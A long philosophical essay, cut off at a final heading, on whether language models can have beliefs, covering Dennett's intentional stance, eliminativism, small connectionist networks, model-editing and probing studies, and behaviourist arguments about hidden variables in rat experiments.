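Suppose a language model receives output from a software tool showing that some code failed its test. The model reports the failure, does not release the code, starts repairing it, and gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Under a behavioural definition, this is enough for the model to believe that the code failed. A hidden-nature definition requires the state behind the model's behaviour to be of the same kind as the states behind ours, and whether it is depends on the level at which we compare them.

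At the neural level, the answer is no because the model has no neurons, so no experiment is needed. The same reasoning would exclude the Martians if their brains were sufficiently unlike ours. At the computational level, the answer depends on how finely we describe the computation. If the kind includes the exact steps by which people store and retrieve what they know, the model almost certainly does something different, and some people may differ from others too. If the kind requires only that a single stored item be used in speech, planning and inference, the model might qualify. At the representational level, the model needs only a state that represents the code as having failed and guides what the model does. This standard is the easiest to meet, but it hardly differs from Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, so adopting it nearly returns us to a role definition.

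Neural networks have made multiple realizability less speculative. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call them the most plausible examples so far of human psychological capacities in something other than a brain. They cite evidence that networks predict human neural responses well in several domains. They also note that researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from language models' internal states, and that this structure seems to play a causal part in the models' grammatical behaviour. McGrath and Russin say that proving any particular network realises a human capacity would take more detailed technical and philosophical work.

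These results are at most suggestive evidence of belief. A model's hidden states could predict activity in a reader's brain merely because both depend on the same features of the text, such as its topic or how common its words are. A system could also represent the grammar of "the code failed" without having a belief about whether the code failed.

Supporters of the identity theory can resist the whole comparison with an argument that William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made in 1999. They argued that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function, so animals with physically different brains can still share brain states. McGrath and Russin reply that this might work for animals, but a network could share a "brain state" with us only if function were the sole criterion. The identity theorist would then be using "brain state" to mean the same sort of abstract state that the theory's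 opponents had in mind.

McGrath and Russin also reject the idea that physical details are irrelevant if minds are multiply realizable. People can play chess with wooden pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so a piece's size and shape don't make it a pawn. But someone who had to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. Details of brains and networks could similarly help researchers discover what belief is, even if belief is neither a neural kind nor an electronic one.

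On a hidden-nature definition of belief, researchers would need to take three steps to settle whether the model believes that the code failed. First, they would have to choose a level at which to compare brains and networks, for reasons that do not depend on the verdict about networks, e.g. because it is the most specific level at which people with rather different brains are still alike. Second, they would have to identify the state at that level that produces the behaviour of human believers. Third, they would have to look for a matching state in the network and check that altering it has the effects that a change of mind has in a person. The second step is the main obstacle, because nobody has yet identified the inner kind that human beliefs belong to, and researchers cannot record and overwrite any state they choose in a living brain, as they can in a network.

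The samples that fix the meaning of "belief" may also change before anyone discovers their hidden nature. Many people already say that chatbots believe things. If chatbots become some of the standard examples from which children learn the word, "belief" will name something that people and chatbots share, provided they share something suitable. Putnam would presumably count this as a new meaning, as he would if settlers on Twin Earth began to call both H2O and XYZ "water". We would not have discovered that today's models had beliefs in the current sense of the word, just as the settlers would not have discovered that XYZ was water all along.

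## Treating belief as a pattern in behaviour, or dropping the term

Nobody has identified what kind of inner state human beliefs are, yet people have always been able to tell fairly reliably who believes what. Interpretationists conclude that believing must consist in something people can already detect, a pattern in a person's behaviour. Eliminativists doubt that there is any such inner kind to identify, and expect science to drop the word "belief".

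### The intentional stance

The best-known form of interpretationism comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was already working on it in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts two views of whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge. The question might be like asking whether he has a virus, an internal matter that outsiders can only guess at, or like asking whether he has style, where the answer depends partly on the asker's interests. Dennett thinks each view is half right. It is an objective fact that the man has the belief, but people can discern this only by using a certain method of prediction, and confirm it only by seeing how well the method works.

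An alarm clock helps to explain the method. Someone who knew exactly what the clock was made of could work out from the laws of physics when it would ring. It is far easier to assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do, and to look at where they put the alarm hand. Dennett calls these methods the physical stance and the design stance. (The design stance fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium.) For people and animals there is a third method, the intentional stance:

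1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its purpose and its place in the world.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

The main rule for the second step is to credit a person with believing all the truths that matter to her and that her experience has put within reach. A woman who has just walked home under dark clouds therefore believes that it will rain. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, she may wrongly think the shop is open because she correctly believes that a friend said so and meant it. The third step starts from things that nearly everybody wants, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. The interpreter first assumes that the person is perfectly rational, then lowers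 that estimate as her conduct requires.

According to Dennett, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. He doesn't treat successful prediction as evidence of a further state that is the real belief.

Interpretationism differs from a behavioural definition in that it does not translate mental terms one by one. The behaviourist could not translate "she believes it will rain" without mentioning what the woman wants. An interpretationist attributes the belief and the want together, along with many others, and asks how well the whole set makes sense of what she does. If she leaves her umbrella at home but has cancelled a picnic, the best interpretation is probably that she expects rain and does not mind getting wet. No sentence about umbrellas and picnics means the same as "she expects rain", so nothing can replace the word "expects".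 The interpreter also needs a standard of rationality to judge what she ought to believe.

Dennett applies the strategy to mammals, clams, chess computers and even a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. If any successful prediction were sufficient for belief, very many things would have beliefs. But we can predict everything the thermostat does from "the thermostat switches off at 20 degrees", without mentioning belief, whereas nobody has a comparably short alternative for predicting a person. This difference is one of degree, and an interpretationist should probably accept that having beliefs is also a matter of degree. Block's lookup machine is a harder case, because we could use the intentional stance to predict its remarks as well as we predict Aunt Bertha's. An interpretationist has to count the machine as a believer or add a condition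 about how a believer produces its behaviour.

### When a pattern is real

In 1987 Dennett sketched what he saw as an emerging consensus among interpretationists. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him as writing that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although talk of beliefs is practically indispensable. If that were the whole view, interpretationists would differ from eliminativists only in continuing to use the word "belief".

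In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a firmer view, which he calls mild realism. His example is a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, but some dots are printed in the wrong colour. Transmitting the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than this dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

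Information theory can make the example exact. If a proportion p of the dots is wrong, and the mistakes are random, the most efficient code for them needs on average about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Describing the bars themselves adds only a few more bits. With 1% of the dots wrong, recording the mistakes takes about 73 bits, far fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot. With a quarter of them wrong, it takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving, so there is still a pattern. With half of them wrong, it takes all 900, and the pattern has gone. A description can therefore pick out something real even if it gets many details wrong, and Dennett thinks this is true of descriptions in terms of belief and desire.

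His other example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are, and is otherwise off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. But some shapes move across the grid and interact, and with about 10¹³ squares one could build a computer out of them that plays chess. An observer who guesses that the grid is playing chess can predict it by looking for the best move, without updating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly. Like a neural network, the grid has no hidden parts, yet someone could record every square without noticing the chess.

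Jerry Fodor holds that patterns in behaviour are not enough, and that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, rather like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replies that many small causes can jointly produce an orderly result without resembling it, provided that evolution or learning favours the result. For example, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although no bird contains a statement of them. He also thinks that language encourages the idea of inner sentences, because people who have to put a conviction into words make it more exact than it was. Similarly, a customer who asks for baked beans has no exact number in mind and would be surprised if the waiter asked how many.

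This view has to accept that two competing interpretations can both be good. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that one of them has the true pattern. The semantic objector asked what two observers could disagree about if they shared a complete record of someone's brain and behaviour. On Dennett's view, they may disagree about which interpretation predicts her better, and that question has an answer. If both predict equally well, there may be nothing left to disagree about.

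### Interpreting language models

Some interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have deliberately adopted Dennett's view. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. They chose this view partly because it is more liberal than requiring a believer to contain an explicit representation of what it believes. They think such a representation might be sufficient for belief, but not necessary.

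They found the method harder to apply to language models than to animals. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of them can often guess the third. It is fairly safe to assume that a dog wants food, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and it can be hard to tell whether the prompt changed them or only led the model to play a part. If a man says the ice is safe but won't step onto it, his conduct gives us reason to doubt that he believes it. A model that only converses has no conduct apart from its words, so we can't check its claims in this way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are similarly cautious. They argue that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether what the models write is stable enough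 to count as pursuing goals.

These difficulties are smaller for a model that uses software tools. If the model in the failed-code example holds back the release and starts on repairs, "it believes the code failed" predicts a good deal of its behaviour, even if the model wavers when someone questions it. The evidence condition and the MASK rule give different results for this model, but an interpretationist need not choose between them in advance. The better attribution is the one that predicts more of what the model does next, which researchers can measure. A 2026 experiment, for example, tested how well one inferred belief predicts a model's behaviour.

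### Common sense as a theory that may be false

Interpretationists take successful prediction to show that people have beliefs. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that false theories can predict well too. He first argues that common-sense psychology is a theory. When people explain each other's conduct, they rely on rough laws such as this one:

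for every x, p and q, if x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, x believes that q

This has the same form as a law of physics, with propositions in place of numbers. A set of such laws can seem obvious and still be false, like the old belief that the heavens turn around the earth every day.

Churchland then gives three reasons to doubt common-sense psychology. It explains little or nothing about sleep, mental illness, the retrieval of memories or the way infants learn before they have language. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people now use it to explain fewer things than they once did, when they attributed anger to the wind and the sea. Finally, it is isolated from physics, biology and neuroscience, which increasingly fit together. He concludes that it is a serious candidate for elimination, but that the evidence so far supports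 no stronger conclusion.

The first reason is the weakest, because people never introduced the word "belief" to explain sleep. Learning is a fairer example, since it involves changes of belief. Decision theory counts against the charge of stagnation, because it replaced plain belief and desire with exact degrees of each and used these to make new predictions. The third reason, isolation from neighbouring theories, seems the most serious, but a theory can be isolated because nobody has yet found the connection.

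Churchland also argues against role definitions. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have saved this bad theory by claiming that "ensouled by mercury" had only ever meant a functional state, that of being disposed to shine, melt and so on, whatever the underlying matter was like. This is a good objection to anybody who keeps weakening a role until something fills it. It is a weaker objection to Lewis's account, on which a term names nothing unless some state comes close enough to fitting the whole theory.

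### Two small networks

Churchland had already drawn eliminativist conclusions from speculation about networks like the brain's. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained an actual network to show what a memory without beliefs might look like. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that it does work like that.

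The argument depends on the premise that when people talk of beliefs, they assume that beliefs are separable states that have a meaning and that cause other beliefs and actions. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity. A person can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also act separately. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both, and people assume that there is generally a fact about which it was.

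The first network, Network A, judges whether short sentences are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence has a code of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so that "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. With x₁ to x₁₆ for the inputs, the network computes

hⱼ = f(wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼ₁₆x₁₆ + bⱼ), for each of the four hidden units

y = f(v₁h₁ + … + v₄h₄ + c)

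where f is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The w's and v's are the strengths of the connections, and the b's and c are constants called biases. This comes to 73 adjustable numbers. An output y near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false".

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten truths, such as "Fish have scales", and six falsehoods, such as "Cats have gills". They used back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts all 73 numbers to reduce the error, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. The network also correctly classified some sentences that were not in its training set, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

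They draw three conclusions:

- No part of Network A represents the proposition that dogs have fur. Many of its connections and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each holds information about many propositions. So it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about paws played a part when it answered a question about fur.
- Network B stores one more proposition than Network A, but the two differ in many small ways throughout, and none of the differences is the stored proposition. In older models of memory, which gave each proposition its own node in a diagram, one could add or delete a single node.
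- Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others with slightly different training. These networks have nothing in common that one can describe in terms of units and connections. If people were like this, those who believe that dogs have fur would not form a natural group, and psychologists could not expect to find laws about them.

Comparing the two networks does not show what it takes to store the seventeenth sentence. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two networks trained on the same 16 sentences would probably also differ throughout. A better experiment would have started with the finished Network A and looked for a change that added "Fish have eggs" without changing its other answers.

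### Replies to Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Some critics, including Dennett, doubted that such networks could ever store hundreds of thousands of propositions. Ramsey and colleagues could answer that their thesis was only conditional, and language models have since shown that neural networks can store that many.

Other critics suggested that a belief might be the pattern of values that the network's four hidden units take on when it receives an input such as "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern of activation disappears as soon as the input changes, and a network has at most one pattern at a time. The critics can then say that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But in Network A the same 73 numbers underlie all these dispositions, so it is hard to see how one disposition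 could be active while another was idle, as the two beliefs in Clouseau's case can be.

A different reply is that people who talk about beliefs assume nothing about how the mind stores them. Bogdan (2015) argues that common-sense psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and is not committed to any particular architecture of the mind. Dennett's view has the same implication, because the pattern he describes needs no matching internal structure. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that a science may fail to vindicate common sense without showing that it is false. Quantum physics, for example, has no terms for tables and chairs, but this does not show that they don't exist.

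Ramsey and colleagues seem right that people ordinarily expect Clouseau's question to have an answer. It is much less clear that people would stop talking about beliefs if it turned out to have none. They might decide that he believed both things and that no fact determines which one influenced him. In Papineau's terms, separability may belong to the "perhaps" group.

### Editing one fact at a time

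Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store propositions in a hidden but separable way, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was up to their critics to show that networks were likely to store propositions like this.

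A little algebra shows that it is at least possible. Suppose that a layer receives a list of numbers k, which encodes a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and multiplies it by a table of weights W to get another list, which encodes where the thing is. Someone wants the layer to give a new answer, v*, for one subject, k*. She can replace W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Here k*ᵀk* is the sum of the squares of the numbers in k*. Multiplying out gives W′k* = v*, as she wanted. For any subject k at right angles to k* (k*ᵀk = 0), W′k equals Wk, so the old answer doesn't change. She has changed one fact by itself, even though it has no place of its own in the table and changing it may alter every number there. Stored facts can therefore be widely distributed and still be separable.

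In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a more refined version of this formula on language models. After they changed the weights in a single layer, a model wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt, and what it wrote about other facts mostly stayed the same. Later methods changed thousands of facts at once.

These edits do not quite show that the researchers had found separate beliefs. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that edits could succeed in layers where the usual tests indicated that the fact was not stored, so an edit may override an answer without changing whatever used to produce it. That year, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to adjust related facts, whereas a person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would stop recommending it to visitors to Paris.

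Researchers have also tried to implant facts by training a model on many invented documents that take the fact for granted. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Slocum and others in which this sometimes produced a belief but sometimes failed, especially when the fact was implausible. They point out that testing for an implanted belief requires the same methods as testing for any other. An interpretationist would expect this, since success depends on how the model behaves across many situations, not on what the researchers did to it.

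Activations provide another kind of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, researchers could identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered the part of the activations that represented a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. A network has one pattern of activation at a time, as Ramsey and colleagues said, but here that pattern contains many separable parts, each with its own meaning and effects. These parts are temporary, so they are more like what someone has in mind at the moment than like a long-held belief.

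The evidence refutes the assumption that a network cannot have separable, meaningful causes inside it if it learns to store facts across many connections. It does not show that everything a language model has learnt is separable, or that human memory works in the same way. The conditional thesis might still be true, but we can no longer safely assume that large trained networks are like Network A in the way the argument requires.

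### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if human memory did turn out to be like Network A, we would still have to ask whether it follows that nobody believes anything. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, Stich distinguishes two claims that eliminativists make. The weaker is that beliefs will play no part in a mature science of behaviour, and the stronger is that beliefs do not exist. To establish the stronger claim, eliminativists need to know what the word "belief" would have to refer to.

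In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) show that the case for eliminativism depends on which theory of reference is assumed. Eliminativists usually assume a descriptive theory like Lewis's, on which "belief" names nothing if nothing comes close to fitting what people assume about beliefs. William Lycan prefers a theory like Putnam's, on which a word can name something even if most of what people say about that thing is wrong. He is therefore willing to give up large parts of common-sense psychology and still hold that beliefs exist. Stich points out that the crudest form of each theory makes the question too easy. If a small error is enough to stop a word from referring, beliefs don't exist, but neither does anything today's physics describes, since physicists will surely correct their current theories. If no error is ever enough, we would have to accept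 that phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

Philosophers usually choose between theories of reference by consulting their intuitions about imaginary cases. In one of Kripke's cases, people know Gödel only as the man who proved a certain theorem, but he stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. Mallon and colleagues report that Americans were more likely than students in Hong Kong to agree with Kripke that "Gödel" still refers to the thief. They conclude that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference. *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2010) replies that answers about this one case do not decide between the theories. The case also concerns a personal name, and "belief" may work differently.

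There is a further gap in the argument even if someone finds the right theory for "belief". Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set the argument out roughly as follows:

1. What people assume about beliefs is radically false.
2. A theoretical term refers only to things that have most of the properties its theory gives them.
3. So "belief" refers to nothing.
4. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
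5. So there are no beliefs.

Line 4 needs an argument, even though it looks trivial. Line 2 equates referring with fitting most of a description, so someone has to show that line 4 is true of that relation. Lycan also needs line 4 to prove that there *are* beliefs, but with a different relation in place of this one. The two relations pick out different things, so line 4 cannot be true of both. Bishop and Stich know of no one on either side who has tried to show that line 4 is true of their own side's relation.

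Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, suggests that Churchland could avoid relying on intuitions about reference by proposing a more precise concept of belief and defending it as useful. Astronomers did something like this in 2006, when they adopted a stricter definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. This approach is sensible, but it changes what the eliminativist has shown. "There are no beliefs" would be true in the way that "Pluto is not a planet" is true, partly because of a discovery and partly because of a decision about a word. Someone else could propose a concept of belief that does not require separable causes, and psychologists might find it more useful.

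Ramsey and colleagues saw part of the problem. They note that when Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, nobody concluded that the planets did not exist, whereas chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston. They know of no general rule that separates the two kinds of case, and they call it a judgement call. If neuroscientists found that human memory works like Network A, one person could say that nobody has ever believed anything, and another that beliefs have turned out not to be separable. Even if they agreed about all 73 numbers in Network A, neither could show that the other was wrong without a theory of reference, which the eliminativist's argument does not supply.

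## When behaviour is evidence for one hidden variable

People who disagree about what "belief" refers to can still ask whether assuming that someone has an inner state should change how we expect them to behave. If it shouldn't, the semantic objector seems right that the state explains nothing, whichever theory of reference is true. Psychologists argued about this for decades, mostly using experiments on rats, and the same reasoning now applies to language models.

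### Shorthand and hypotheses

By the 1940s, psychologists who studied learning routinely used quantities such as "drive" and "habit strength" to connect what they did to a rat with what the rat did next. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought that their colleagues were using such terms in two different ways. An intervening variable is a quantity calculated from measurements, so its name is only shorthand for that calculation. A hypothetical construct is an entity or process that is supposed to exist but has not been observed. The resistance of a wire is an intervening variable, because it only tells us how many amperes a given number of volts will produce. Electrons are hypothetical constructs, because physicists who talk about them mean more than any set of statements about volts and amperes.

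Clark Hull's habit strength, H, is a psychological example. Leaving hunger and similar factors aside, Hull took the strength of a rat's response to be proportional to

H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the size of the reward, t the delay before the rat gets it, t′ the interval between the signal and the response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. Hull named the whole product habit strength, but he could have named each of the four factors separately, or multiplied three of them together and named the result. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways of doing this. Asking whether habit strength exists therefore means asking whether rats' responses depend on w, t, t′ and N as the equation requires. Anyone who accepts data showing that they do must also accept habit strength.

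But if Hull adds that H measures some change in the rat's nervous system, he gives H what MacCorquodale and Meehl call "surplus meaning", which makes it a hypothetical construct. The equation might then fit every rat even if the theory were false. Similarly, a physicist who assumes that a gas consists of tiny particles obeying the laws of mechanics can derive the law that its pressure times its volume is constant at a given temperature, but she can't deduce from that law that the gas consists of such particles.

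They did not object to hypothetical constructs as such, only to switching from one use of a word to the other without saying so. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, and later explain a patient's troubles by saying that his libido has been flowing, or has met a dam and returned to an earlier channel. But the nervous system has no channels through which libido could literally flow. Skinner kept almost entirely to intervening variables, so findings about the brain did not threaten his account. Anyone who posits inner processes, however, has to consider whether the brain could contain them.

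"Belief" can also refer either to a summary of what someone has observed or to a state inside them. Somebody might say "she believes it will rain" merely to summarise the clouds she has seen and the forecasts she has heard, weighted by how much each usually affects her behaviour. The semantic objection is right that we can do without belief in this sense. But most people presumably mean that something inside her has these causes and effects, and they need to know whether that additional claim changes what they should expect.

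### Skipping the middle link

Skinner thought that a hidden variable such as thirst made no difference to the analysis of behaviour. In Chapter 3 of *Science and Human Behavior*, he remarks that telling someone to get an animal to drink by making it thirsty is no help unless one also tells him how. Once he knows to keep water from it for a day, for instance, he can forget about the thirst. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he held that they "are not relevant in a functional analysis", his term for an account of how behaviour depends on the environment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly describes his position as silence about inner states.

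The argument works well for a simple chain. Let E be a day without water, I thirst and B drinking. If E affects B only through I, then

P(B | E) = P(I | E) × P(B | I) + P(not-I | E) × P(B | not-I)

Suppose that a day without water makes 90% of rats thirsty, and that 80% of thirsty rats drink, as do 10% of the others. Then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so 73% of the rats will drink. But anyone could have found this figure by counting the rats that drank, without considering thirst. We can also infer very little from it about how many rats were thirsty or how likely thirsty rats were to drink. If only 70% were thirsty but all of those drank, along with 10% of the others, the result would again be 73%.

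Someone who could detect thirst directly would make better predictions, since she could predict an 80% chance of drinking for some rats and 10% for others. But even this advantage disappears if each link of the chain lawfully determines the next, as Skinner assumed. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts the point about chains. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), he says that data on how often one kind of response follows one kind of stimulus can't discriminate between models with zero, one or two intervening variables. He disagrees with Skinner about cases where a state has more than one effect.

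### Two effects of one state

Suppose an experimenter keeps water from 200 rats for the same number of hours. She then gives each rat a lever that delivers water and, later, a dish of water made bitter with quinine. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that half the rats become thirsty. A thirsty rat has an 80% chance of pressing the lever and, independently, an 80% chance of drinking the bitter water. For the other rats, both chances are 20%. On average, the results will be as follows.

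| Rats | Press and drink | Press only | Drink only | Neither | Drinkers among those that press | Drinkers among those that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thirsty | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 not thirsty | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| All 200 | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 | 68% | 32% |

Among all 200 rats, those that press the lever are about twice as likely to drink the bitter water as those that don't. Among the thirsty rats alone, knowing that a rat pressed the lever doesn't help predict whether it will drink, and the same is true among the rats that aren't thirsty. Philosophers say that thirst "screens off" each response from the other.

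The experimenter cannot see which rats are thirsty, so she has only the bottom row. But suppose that the hours without water affected the two responses separately, with nothing in common between them. Half the rats would still press the lever and half would still drink, but 50 rats would do both, not 68. The two hypotheses therefore predict different frequencies for things that anyone can observe. In general, if a proportion q of the rats is thirsty, the proportion that gives both responses exceeds what independence would imply by

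q(1 − q) × (difference that thirst makes to pressing) × (difference that thirst makes to drinking)

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 18 rats in 200.

This answers Skinner's claim that inner states are irrelevant to the relation between environment and behaviour, but it shows little about thirst. Lively rats might press more levers and try more dishes than sluggish ones, or some rats might have found a puddle in the cage, an environmental cause of the kind Skinner would probably have looked for. Either would produce much the same bottom row. Two responses are also a weak test, because a hidden yes-or-no variable can reproduce any correlation between two yes-or-no responses. With ten responses, a model with one such variable has only 21 adjustable numbers (one for how common the hidden state is and two for each response) to fit the frequencies of 1,024 possible patterns, so it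 will usually fail unless it is roughly right.

Behaviourists have responded to this argument. The Behaviorist Book Club's *The epistemologies of parsimony* summarises Smith's 2017 review of the book in which Sober develops it. Smith accepts that recording several responses at once could produce data that challenge purely environmental accounts, but notes that behaviour analysts would want to see the data first. That seems reasonable, since the argument only establishes that such data are possible.

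### Miller's nine arrows

Several causes may also act through one state. In a 2017 paper on Skinner's argument, Sober maintains that positing an inner state with two environmental causes, such as thirst in rats, changes what we should expect. If there is only one response, we must assume something about how the causes combine, because we can always choose levels of thirst that match whatever the rats do. With several causes and several effects, much weaker assumptions are enough.

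The psychologist Neal Miller published the classic example in 1959. An experimenter can make a rat drink by keeping water from it, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can measure the result by how fast the rat presses a lever for water, how much it drinks, or how much quinine it takes to stop it drinking. There are 3 × 3 = 9 relations to discover if each cause affects each response directly, but 3 + 3 = 6 if all three causes act through thirst. With two causes and two responses, there would be four relations either way. With ten of each, there would be 100 relations without thirst as an intermediate variable and 20 with it.

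A smaller number of arrows is convenient, but convenience is no evidence that thirst exists. The evidence comes from what the six-arrow diagram forbids. Suppose that cause i raises thirst by aᵢ units, and that each unit of thirst raises response j by bⱼ. The effect of cause i on response j is then

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ × bⱼ

so that, for any two causes and any two responses,

c₁₁ × c₂₂ = c₁₂ × c₂₁

Suppose a day without water adds 40 lever presses and 20 millilitres of drinking, and dry food adds 20 presses. If both responses increase in proportion to thirst alone, dry food must add 10 millilitres of drinking. If it adds 15, the responses do not all depend on a single quantity in this way. Three causes and three responses give nine effects. Since the unit of thirst is arbitrary, five measured effects are enough to determine all nine, which leaves four predictions to test.

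Real rats may not be so orderly, and the effects need not be proportional. But if a thirstier rat does more of everything on the list, and dry food makes rats press the lever more than an injection does, then dry food can't make them drink less than the injection does. Miller knew that such a prediction could fail. In 1950 he and two colleagues reported on rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. When food was freely available, these rats ate more than normal ones, but they worked less hard for it and gave up sooner when it was bitter. A single quantity called "hunger" cannot be both higher and lower than normal, so either there are several quantities or the damage also affected eating by some other route.

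A behaviourist could adopt the equation c₁₁ × c₂₂ = c₁₂ × c₂₁ as a law about rats without mentioning thirst or any other inner state, and Craig's theorem would lead us to expect that such a replacement exists. But a psychologist who had only nine separate laws would have no reason to expect the nine numbers to fit together, whereas one who suspects a common state can predict four of them before running the experiment. Positing a hidden variable therefore changes what she should expect, even though she could describe those expectations without mentioning it.

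### Chimpanzees that steal food

In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober had already proposed a procedure for comparing models with and without intervening variables. He applied it to an experiment on conditioning and to the dispute about whether chimpanzees have beliefs about the minds of others. In one set of studies, low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant chimpanzee could see and went for food hidden from it. They may have understood what the dominant animal saw, or they may just have learnt that a dominant animal takes food when there is a clear line between the food and its eyes. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk defend the second interpretation, and in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) they raise the possibility that people can't help imagining the chimpanzee's mind as like their own.

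Sober suggests combining two experiments from 2006 in which chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor. In one, they nearly always reached through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In the other, they nearly always chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. In the combined test, each chimpanzee would face both choices in quick succession. If chimpanzees think about what the human will notice, that thought should influence both choices, so those that choose the opaque tunnel should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor. If they instead have separate rules for lines of sight and noise, the two choices should be uncorrelated when all the animals face the same stimuli.

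Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that a chimpanzee could connect the two tasks without any idea of a mind. It might have learnt that it keeps the food when others do not detect it, where "detect" means only what it does when litmus paper detects acid. Hiding behind a rock and suppressing a food call would both be ways of avoiding detection. Such an animal would also tend to pick both the opaque tunnel and the quiet door, so the experiment could not distinguish it from one that thinks about minds. Andrews makes a similar objection to a proposed test in which a chimpanzee wears opaque goggles and then has to choose whom to steal from. The chimpanzee might learn from wearing them only that animals in those goggles can't do things.

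The objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out inferring a common cause. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes evidence that two things have a common cause from evidence about what that cause is like. For example, at about 18 months, children begin to sort objects into categories without prompting and to ask for the name of everything. Around the same time, they also begin to find hidden objects and to use the word "gone". Changes within each of these pairs are correlated, but changes across the pairs are not. This is evidence against a single cause, such as a general improvement in memory or attention, and for a separate cause for each pair. It doesn't show that either cause is a new theory of the world.

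### Sixteen questions about the same patient

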